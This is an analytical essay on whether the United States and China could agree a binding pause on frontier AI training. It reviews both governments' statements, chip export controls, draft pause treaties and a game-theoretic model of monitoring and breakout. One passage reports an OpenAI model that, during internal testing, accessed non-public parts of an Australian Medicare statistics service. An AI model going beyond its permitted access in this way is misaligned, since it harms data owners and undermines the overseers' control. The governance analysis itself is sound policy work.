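China's planned AI legislation would be better evidence of whether it would join a pause if it covered the training of frontier models. ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) that China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company can train a model for its own use without following them. Life-cycle standards could cover such training. But earlier plans for legislation have slipped. An AI law was in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023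 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025.

China's industrial policy gives mixed evidence about whether it would join a pause. In 2017 the government set out to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI, with a target of 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Companies could pursue those targets with existing models, so a pause might hinder China less than its ambitions suggest. But DeepSeek is planning a data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, which suggests it isn't content with today's models, and the state is spending heavily on the factories that make such chips.

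China specialists disagree about which of these motives would prevail. Sheehan argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about catastrophic risks had spread from scientists to policymakers, though it remained entangled with technological competition. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, were much more pessimistic in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), arguing that Beijing's ambition and record of mishandling technological disasters made a serious accident especially likely in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, takes a middle position. He thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder it.

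The *Qiushi* essay is evidence for Sheehan's view of where Chinese opinion is heading, but it doesn't show whether Beijing would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. A binding pause would probably require such inspections, and they are the part a closed state has most reason to resist.

The design of a pause would also affect whether China joined. If each country had to stop where it was, China would remain behind the United States, much as it would under a treaty that froze today's nuclear arsenals. If both countries were instead capped at the American level, China could catch up, perhaps within a year. China has far more reason to accept a shared cap than a freeze, and the United States has less.

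The order in which states joined a pause would also affect whether China took part. On 16 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. According to Yicai, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that no one should form closed and exclusive blocs in AI. If American allies wrote the terms of a pause and then invited China to sign, Beijing could easily treat the pause as another such bloc, whatever it thought of the terms.

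### Would Washington accept a binding pause?

Xi and Trump differed on AI at their September summit, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. The headline of *The Business Times*' *'Under human control'* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that Xi said AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse, but its account includes no proposal to limit training. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as writing on the morning of the talks that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

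Trump's other remarks are harder to reconcile with a pause. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In Shenzhen he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Stan reports that his administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. A president who sees AI as a contest with one winner would want to keep developing it even if China stopped, which makes his situation a prisoner's dilemma rather than a trust dilemma.

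The American position has moved a little. In September Trump expected no guardrails, and by November he wanted at least minimal ones. Bessent has been more consistent. In a speech described in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argued that the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks. After Shenzhen he said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. A common ceiling would require the US to give up that lead.

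Company leaders might resist a pause less than expected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both announced in September that they were slowing some of their work. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Industry support for a pause would probably depend on Chinese developers being bound too. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

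A US president who wanted a pause would have trouble making it binding. A treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators present, and New START won 71 votes in 2010, only six more than it needed. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor can drop it. Barack Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme that way in 2015, and Trump withdrew in 2018. Beijing would have to consider whether the United States would keep to a pause under a later president.

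Inspections are another obstacle. American data centres hold at least as many defence and company secrets as the laboratories that the United States refused to open to biological weapons inspectors in 2001.

Judging by their public statements, the United States looks less willing to pause than China. But China can praise restraint without having to act on it as long as it expects the United States to refuse, so its willingness is mostly untested. If the United States offered specific limits with mutual inspection, China's response would reveal more about its intentions than another year of articles in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*.

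### Leverage or trust

People disagree about whether US chip controls would make a deal with China easier or harder to reach, if Washington wanted one. One side holds that China will accept limits only if racing looks unattractive, and that the controls make it so. Amodei made a similar argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted democracies to secure a lead, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries, and to share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperated. He argued that adversaries would eventually do better by accepting this offer than by competing. He was not proposing a pause, but the same reasoning could apply to one.

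Critics of the controls think trust is harder to come by than leverage, and that the controls erode it. Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025) that the American effort to hold China back was feeding a dangerous rivalry, and that the two countries should cooperate. Chinese officials agree, though they have an obvious interest in ending the controls. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". A week later, a commentary by the state-run China Economic Net said that technology and trade barriers leave less room for cooperation.

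An example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose China values a pause that both countries keep at 10, an open race at 5, and a pause that the United States secretly breaks at 0. China then expects to gain by joining if it thinks the United States is more than 50% likely to comply. If chip controls weaken China's prospects in a race and reduce its value to 3, that threshold falls to 30%, as the leverage side would predict. But if the controls also convince Beijing that Washington is hostile, and lower its estimate of the chance of American compliance from 60% to 25%, China would refuse a pause that it would have joined without the controls.

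Washington could then offer to lift the controls if China signed. If that made a pause that the United States honored worth 14 to China instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 21% and China would join after all. In this example, the controls help produce a deal only if Washington is willing to lift them.

The US has shown no public sign that it would give up its chip controls. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and the administration had just tightened its rules on remote access. Giving up the controls would also speed up any Chinese breakout from a pause, which the example doesn't account for.

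The record so far gives each side some support. The United States tightened its chip controls two weeks before the Bletchley summit in October 2023, and again three days before the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026. China attended both meetings and agreed to something each time. Controls therefore don't automatically end talks, though talks are easy to continue when nothing under discussion is binding. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation used part of the only round of talks to complain about American restrictions. That could mean the restrictions were hindering cooperation, or that China would make concessions to have them removed.

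Beijing has let in so few of the H200 chips Washington approved for sale that offering more won't give Washington much leverage. Beijing might place more value on better chips, or on the lithography machines China cannot yet make.

A deal reached after the controls were relaxed would not show whether leverage or trust had produced it, because the relaxation could be seen as either a concession traded for the deal or a reassurance. Better evidence for leverage would be a Chinese offer to accept limits or inspections in exchange for specific chips or machines, especially if the offer came after new controls had slowed Chinese developers. The trust explanation would be supported if China refused a generous offer because the next president might reverse it, or if it accepted closer checks after small promises had been kept, without asking for chips in return.

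The incident channel could supply some of this evidence early. In June, during internal testing, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese government system, the US would have to decide whether to tell China before it found out on its own, and China would then have to judge whether to believe the explanation.

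## Three draft agreements and how they treat the remaining states

Research groups, not governments, have written the most detailed draft agreements for an AI pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and the AI Futures Project would both begin with a deal between the United States and China. Other proposals begin with middle powers, countries such as France, Japan and South Korea that have AI researchers or a role in the chip supply chain but no frontier developer.

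| Proposal | Who moves first | Everyone else | What is supposed to move Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | United States and China | Join and get chips, or stay out and lose them | Shared fear of superintelligence |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | United States and China | Observers with almost no vote | Shared fear, plus the power to disable each other's data centres |
| Middle-power ban | Countries with 20% of world GDP and population | Rising trade penalties, including for superpowers | Trade and the chip supply chain |
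| Joint frontier project | Europe and other mid-sized economies | Possible customers | A frontier model to bargain with |

### Two governments with a veto

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, and both would have to consent to every decision. Scher and colleagues want few vetoes so that the rules can change quickly. Other countries could sign and join some discussions, but according to MIRI's *Summary*, the council might never have a third member.

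The vetoes would let China and the United States each block inspections of their own sites. Any member could request a surprise inspection, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. Either superpower could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Inspectors would always be present at declared data centres, so the veto matters mainly for suspected secret ones. The draft partly compensates by having each superpower run its own verification effort and by letting any member act on credible evidence without the council's permission. If one superpower cheated in secret, enforcement would depend on what the other was willing to do alone.

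### A cap far below the frontier

Members could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to retrain an existing one. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models.

If training a frontier model today takes 10²⁷ operations, the cap is a thousandth of that. Scher and colleagues set it low partly to leave room for better training methods. If those methods keep improving at the recent pace, a model trained at the cap in a little over six years would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ operations today. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and AI chips. Scher and colleagues think governments could keep track of many of the people able to do this research, since the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

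A low cap increases the number of states that could break it. About 80 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year, whereas 10²⁷ would take about 80,000. Almost any government could get 80 chips. Breaking the cap would not by itself produce dangerous AI, but the coalition would have to watch many more states.

To make illegal training visible, the draft would give members 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, into declared sites. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A hundred H100s draw about 70 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply, while 100,000 draw 70 megawatts. The draft thus tries to control some clusters that are too small for governments to find reliably.

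### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must work out what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would combine several checks. Large training runs need many chips to exchange results constantly, but a small group can answer users' questions on its own. So inspectors could limit the speed of the links between groups of chips, and measure power use and network traffic for signs of training.

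Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would repeat some of the work to see whether the results matched. If 1% of the declared jobs were false and inspectors repeated 300 chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that the operator has declared every chip and cannot predict which jobs the inspectors will pick. The later stages of training are harder to recognise because a model that learns by attempting tasks spends much of its time producing answers, as it does in ordinary use.

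These checks reduce but don't eliminate the risk that inspectors might see too much, the problem that defeated biological inspections. Power readings reveal little, but an inspector who repeats a job needs its code and data. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips might reveal less than repeating the job would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a government's secret attempts to defeat it. Until then, they would rely on on-site inspectors and require chips that nobody could verify to be switched off.

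### What countries outside could do

A pause between the superpowers would not last long if nobody enforced it in other countries. Scher and colleagues expect the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. MIRI has also listed less direct ways countries outside the agreement could damage it. The table lists the main ones and the draft's response to each.

| Harm | Response |
|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | Deny chips, then use sanctions, sabotage or force |
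| Hosting research that a member has secretly moved abroad | Ban members' citizens and companies from assisting it anywhere |
| Attracting AI researchers | Pay them to do safer work at home, and threaten arrest |
| Finding more efficient training methods | Lower the caps, within days if necessary |
| Undercutting members' AI companies | Ban imports of the outsiders' AI services |
| Making members pay for monitoring | Have the United States and China pay most of the early costs |

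Members would get access to chips for permitted uses, and poorer members would also get technical and financial help. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines for making them. They would also need permission to sell outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in most phones and laptops, which few economies could do without. As with the ozone treaty's trade ban, the threat of losing supplies would grow stronger as more suppliers joined.

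MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries did not join. States with many chips would have to join, but a state with few chips, and no way to make more, could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. On this argument, the coalition's share of the world's chips matters more than how many states belong to it. MIRI also expects outsiders' chips to wear out, though this would make little difference if training methods kept improving. It concedes that outsiders' research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years.

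MIRI wants participation at least as wide as that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But four states built nuclear weapons outside that treaty or after leaving it, and Scher and colleagues accept that a single such failure could be catastrophic with superintelligence. That level of participation would be enough only if no state outside the agreement had many chips.

If denial failed, members could turn to cyberattacks, chip seizures and air strikes as a last resort. They promise not to retaliate against each other for such actions, but a holdout has not made that promise, and attacking a nuclear-armed one would be very dangerous.

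### Plan A: a shared ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026 and was still revising it in late September, according to Timewell (2026). *Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario in which the American government makes only good choices and other governments pursue their own interests. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. AIs of that level work on safety until around 2040, when the scenario allows superintelligence. Alexander argues that a deal with no planned end would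 probably collapse within a few decades.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The United States has roughly 12 million H100 equivalents and China has 1.7 million, so if each hid the remaining 1.5%, the United States would have about 185,000 hidden chips and China about 25,000. The American chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in five months, while the Chinese chips would need about three years. The project calculates that a Chinese effort using these hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A hidden American effort would have seven times as many chips, so Beijing has more reason to worry about hidden chips than Washington does.

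Each country could also shut down the other's new data centres. The chips would eventually have software that let either government halt them, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggests putting some new data centres in third countries, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Either could then destroy the other's data centres there without attacking its home territory.

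There may be too little time to prepare any of this. Alexander thinks the inspection technology would take one or two years to develop. In November the AI Futures Project (2026) forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027, whereas Plan A assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

### Who decides when the two disagree?

Plan A describes a dispute in 2031 over an AI design that can keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a decision procedure. Governments sign agreements partly to settle disputes without relying on raw power, and in this dispute the final threat would be to wreck a large part of the other side's economy.

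One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author added that even an unstructured deal, with open research and the threat of mutual destruction, would be better than the current race. The critic answered that governments would not sign a deal that lacked structure, because a president would be giving a rival a means of crippling the economy, and the rival might use it for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

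Having only two parties makes this problem worse. Two governments cannot outvote each other, so any formal rule between them requires both to agree. If they deadlock, the outcome depends on the default. In MIRI's draft, large training runs stay banned unless both governments agree to allow them. Plan A has no such default for new methods. Third states could break ties, but neither superpower would want to lose a vote that way.

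In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that either the United States or China could carry out its part of the plan. Friedman argues that the plan assumes the United States can direct companies as China does and that China would be as open to audits as the United States. The argument is strongest on China, which would have to reveal work linked to its military and accept outside limits on the Communist Party's discretion.

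*Is it Actually a Deal?* also warns that governments could read most of what people do with AI, because Plan A lets only a small share of chips serve customers without keeping records. The author who replied thought the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use.

### More chips, less time to respond

Plan A holds back improvements in training methods from about 2030 but lets the number of chips keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and less than a day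 in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast). Other states would have far less time to respond to a breakout than if they had never made the deal.

Plan A relies on the threat of mutual destruction to deter states from breaking the agreement, but Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation keeps each side in a nuclear standoff from attacking, but under Plan A it could keep a government from punishing a state that broke the agreement, since that state would destroy the government's data centres in return.

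China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. But both countries keep their chips from before the deal in protected storage, and the United States has ten times as many of those as China. If each country destroyed the other's newer chips, China would be back to a tenth of American computing power.

There are arguments for letting the stock of chips grow. Large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones that use more opaque methods, and a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would matter less if the legal stock were enormous. Forethought accepts that adding chips has safety benefits but leans towards freezing chip production and letting methods improve slowly, because governments could add chips later more easily than they could scrap them. The AI Futures Project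 has conceded that a stricter alternative, Plan S, might be better than Plan A. One reader described Plan S as an attempt to gain more than 25 years.

### The countries that supply and host the chips

Alexander describes the remaining countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and in return get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander thinks including them isn't strictly necessary, because they can't do much with AI.

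The scenario's own figures make that hard to accept. According to Forethought, countries other than the United States and China would hold 45% of the world's computing power by 2040, up from 12% before the deal and more than either superpower would hold. Plan A needs only two states to agree, but it then creates many more states that hold chips, some of which might be able to break the agreement.

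Forethought considers what would happen if Europe could also build frontier AI. Some European data centres would presumably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer shut them all down alone, so it would have to trust China to help. China and Europe could also break the deal together, and the United States might be unable to stop them.

Supplier and host countries would have bargaining power even earlier. Alexander says the chip companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". But the United States needed eleven months to bring Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools into force alongside its own. Mongolia has about 3.5 million people and borders only Russia and China. If it hosted much of America's new AI infrastructure, it could demand large concessions, and its neighbours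 could put pressure on it. Washington and Beijing would need these countries' consent, though they could probably offer enough to get it.

### Middle powers put pressure on both superpowers

Some proposals would have middle powers act without waiting for the United States or China. The most ambitious is a binding agreement that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would restrict AI hardware exports to non-members and AI service imports from them. They would agree in advance on a list of dangerous steps in AI research and the penalty for each, up to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, making it harder for a superpower to single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence.

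The population requirement would be harder to meet than the one for GDP. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada produce more than a quarter of the world's GDP but have only about 9% of its people. Adding India would be enough, but without it they would need several other populous countries. Neither requirement depends on control over chips, so the agreement could take effect without Taiwan or the Netherlands, two of the members best able to hurt a superpower.

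If the main suppliers did join, they could cut off new chips, but not the millions already in American data centres. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military protection. According to the proposal, timing is critical because a superpower that thinks superintelligence is close may accept enormous temporary losses. The proposal probably has its best chance early, when one superpower might join to avoid isolation, which would leave the other isolated.

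In Forethought's view, democratic middle powers have a different source of leverage, because the United States needs their help to beat China. A pause between the superpowers would remove much of that leverage, so these countries might have mixed feelings about one. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests that technically advanced countries with credible institutions could mediate and certify compliance when great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. A pause would make this role more valuable. The mediators would need both superpowers' trust, which they could lose by threatening either with sanctions.

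### A third frontier project

In the Oxford blueprint, Adrien Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to build frontier AI together. They argue that a country without its own frontier model must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which the supplier could degrade or withdraw, or limit its use of them and fall behind. They don't consider open models a safe alternative, because security agencies may block the release of the most capable ones. Brookings agrees that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technologies, and calls a collective effort crucial.

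Pooling makes sense for training because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it. In the blueprint's October 2025 figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100 equivalents, compared with China's 231,000 and America's 1,079,000. Europe's planned gigafactories would add at least 500,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about two months if each chip matched an H100.

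Carrying out the blueprint, which is not a plan for a pause, would complicate one. The superpowers would need the agreement of a third frontier-capable party, whose member governments would first have to agree among themselves. The blueprint calls frontier models "valuable cards" in future negotiations over AI. That may be right, since a group with its own project could offer to stop training in exchange for a vote, while countries without one have nothing comparable to give up. But the offer would be valuable only because the group had become able to break a pause. If several middle powers were going to reach the frontier anyway, one joint project would be easier to include in an agreement than several national ones.

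### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. If a state tried to dominate AI, others could sabotage the attempt, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. This threat should deter each state from trying. MIRI's draft and Plan A also rely on such threats, but they add inspections, and MIRI's draft sets rules for when members may act.

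Additional capable states could make this kind of deterrence stronger. Suppose each rival independently has a 50% chance of detecting a breakout and stopping it in time. With four rivals, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. In practice, however, each rival might leave the dangerous work to another.

More states also mean more chances for a mistaken attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that there is no equally clear signal that a dangerous AI breakout has begun. If each rival had a 5% chance each year of sabotaging a harmless project by mistake, the yearly chance of at least one such attack would rise from 5% with one rival to 19% with four.

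## A model of a two-power pause, and what happens when the rivals are nearly equal

Any pause that starts with the United States and China depends on each having time to react if the other cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time they would have and offers the result as a test for plans such as Plan A. In the model, two rivals can keep a pause for a while, but their time to react shrinks even if both comply, and evenly matched rivals start with less. Most of the inputs are illustrative, so the results show how the parts of the problem interact but do not predict how long a real pause would last.

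### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

The model has a leader and a follower. Both move along a scale from an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. The leader would need 18 months to cover the scale at full speed. The follower starts six months behind and advances both through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the ideas it picks up from the leader.

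Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader halts, the follower gains quickly at first, then has less and less to copy and must rely on its own research.

Let G be the gap when the leader halts, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ (delta) the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If a and δ stay constant, the follower catches up after T months, where

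T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

The ratio δG/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research when the leader halts. The higher the ratio, the longer the leader can stop relative to its original lead.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.2% of the gap a month. While the leader is moving, the follower advances 16.6 points a month, so 100 points is a six-month lead. Once the leader stops, the formula gives 12 months for the follower to catch up, because diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks. When the gap is 10 points, the follower gains less than 5 points a month.

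In Gan's full version, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. That figure comes from fitting the model to two judgments by the AI Futures Project, that the American lead is about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Nobody has measured the share. If the lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12 months, the share would be 58% under the simple formula. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, estimated in an April 2026 evaluation that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, so China may depend on American ideas less than the baseline assumes.

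### What each government gains from cheating

In the game, each government's payoff includes 1 for surviving and another 4 for full strategic control of AI. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control. If only one races, it gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

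| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A government breaks out and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A government waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, the model is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Inspections can change that choice because a government that discovers a breakout in time would rather restart its own programme than wait. The government that broke out then ends up in a race worth 1.0, less than the 2.5 it would get if both paused.

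### The price of deterrence

Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other government has a response window of w months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Compared with a race, an undetected cheat gains 2.2 and a government that complies gains 1.5. Cheating therefore does not pay if

2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, which means mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

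With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Inspectors would then have only a 32% chance of catching a cheating state in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a state gains 0.7 over complying if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if it is caught.

At this level of monitoring, 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed, so a government might reasonably want more protection. Reducing that to 10% would cost each government 5.2 at Gan's baseline cost, more than three times what it gains from the pause. The agreement therefore depends on each government trusting the other to weigh costs and benefits as the model assumes.

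Each government pays 27 for every unit of m. Since it gains 1.5 from a pause over a race, it will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence needs at least 0.383/w. Both conditions can hold only if

w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. If a government has less time than that to respond, enough monitoring to deter its rival would cost more than the pause is worth.

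### Why the window shrinks

Both countries stop capability research during the pause, but they keep adding chips to serve customers and study safety. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), cites that rate for the compute used to train models since the early 2010s. Because research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, it doubles every year. The gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and closes the gap faster.

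| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would prefer to race. In the model, cooperation can last no later than month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months. If the leader needed a month to restart after a finding, that limit would fall to month 14.8, and if it needed two months, to month 10.9.

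The cost of monitoring matters at least as much. At half the baseline cost, the critical window is 3.45 months and cooperation can last until month 31.8. A follower that began cheating then could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule at month 36. At double the baseline cost, the critical window is 13.8 months. This is longer than the 12 months the follower would need to catch up even on the first day, so no agreement can start.

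If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. It would last much longer if compute grew more slowly. Forethought quotes a growth rate for Plan A of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 (26% to 100%). With the other inputs unchanged, cooperation under Gan's equations would then last until about month 42 at the fastest of those rates and month 65 at the middle one. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. If neither country added chips, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months for as long as both complied.

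The two countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. That would make the pause safer, and so more valuable than cheating or racing. In one example where this lowers the risk during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, the agreement can last until month 25.5.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

A follower with more compute needs fewer of the leader's ideas to keep up. It also catches a halted leader much faster, because its own research does not slow down as the gap closes. The follower is six months behind in every row of the table.

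| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after 12 months | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 81% of its progress from the leader | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | Month 18.9 |
| Gets 61% from the leader | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | Month 8.0 |
| Gets 41% from the leader | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| Gets none, has half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | Never |
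| Gets none, has equal compute | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | Never |

The equal follower needs only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag because it has more chips today than the leader had when it made the same progress. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, and neither government would pay for it at the baseline cost. At half that cost, an agreement could start, but in the model it would last only about five months. Monitoring would have to cost about a third of the baseline for cooperation to last a year, and less than a fifth for it to last two years.

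Rivals with similar compute can still start an agreement if one is far enough ahead in capability. Ignoring diffusion, the lead needs to be at least 11.6 months if the follower has as much compute as the leader, or 7.3 months if it has half as much. By the same formula, the lead needs to be about three and a half months if the follower has a seventh of the leader's compute, which is roughly China's position today.

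If the two countries are also equal in capability, whichever secretly makes progress is immediately ahead. Whether a pause can work depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first six months, then at the baseline cost no agreement can start. If it equals the first nine months' progress, cooperation can last until month 5.7, and if it equals the first twelve months' progress, until month 12.4. Equal rivals would therefore find it hardest to pause if they think a small lead could be decisive.

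Inequality between the rivals can also make a pause harder to keep. The baseline assumes that each country would get half the control in a race. If the leader would get 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, so cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9. A large lead gives the leader time to respond, but a follower that expects a smaller share of control has less reason to stay in the pause.

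### Chip controls lengthen the window

Chip controls slow the follower's own research, and better security at the leader's companies slows diffusion. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese labs face export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and that their models may fall up to nine months behind.

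In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Because research speed depends on the square root of compute, this cut would require taking away about 44% of the follower's compute. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

In the model, an agreement lasts longer when the follower has fewer chips. Compute doubles every six months, so halving the follower's stock sets it back six months, and cooperation could last until about month 25 instead of month 18.9. If a domestic chip industry doubled the follower's stock, cooperation would end at about month 13. With eight times the original stock, the agreement would last less than a month.

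Slowing the growth of the follower's stock of compute has a larger effect. If the stock doubled once a year instead of twice, the follower's catch-up time would stay above 6.89 months for more than 40 months, which is longer than the planned pause. A coalition could enforce such a limit on a follower that has to import its chips, but a follower with its own factories would have to agree to the limit, and inspectors would have to check those factories.

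Gan fixes the time the follower has to answer a breakout by the leader at 12 months, but the leader's compute grows too, so this window should also shrink. If a leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, cooperation ends at month 12.4. Limiting both countries' chips could extend it, but restricting only the follower's could not, because by then the follower would have too little protection against the leader.

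Chip controls might also change what each side expects from a race. A control that halved the follower's compute would add six months to the agreement. If it also raised the leader's expected share of control from 50% to 55%, the follower would have less reason to cooperate, which would shorten the agreement by about eight months. Gan notes that the two effects would work in opposite directions but does not link them in the model.

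### How far to trust the model

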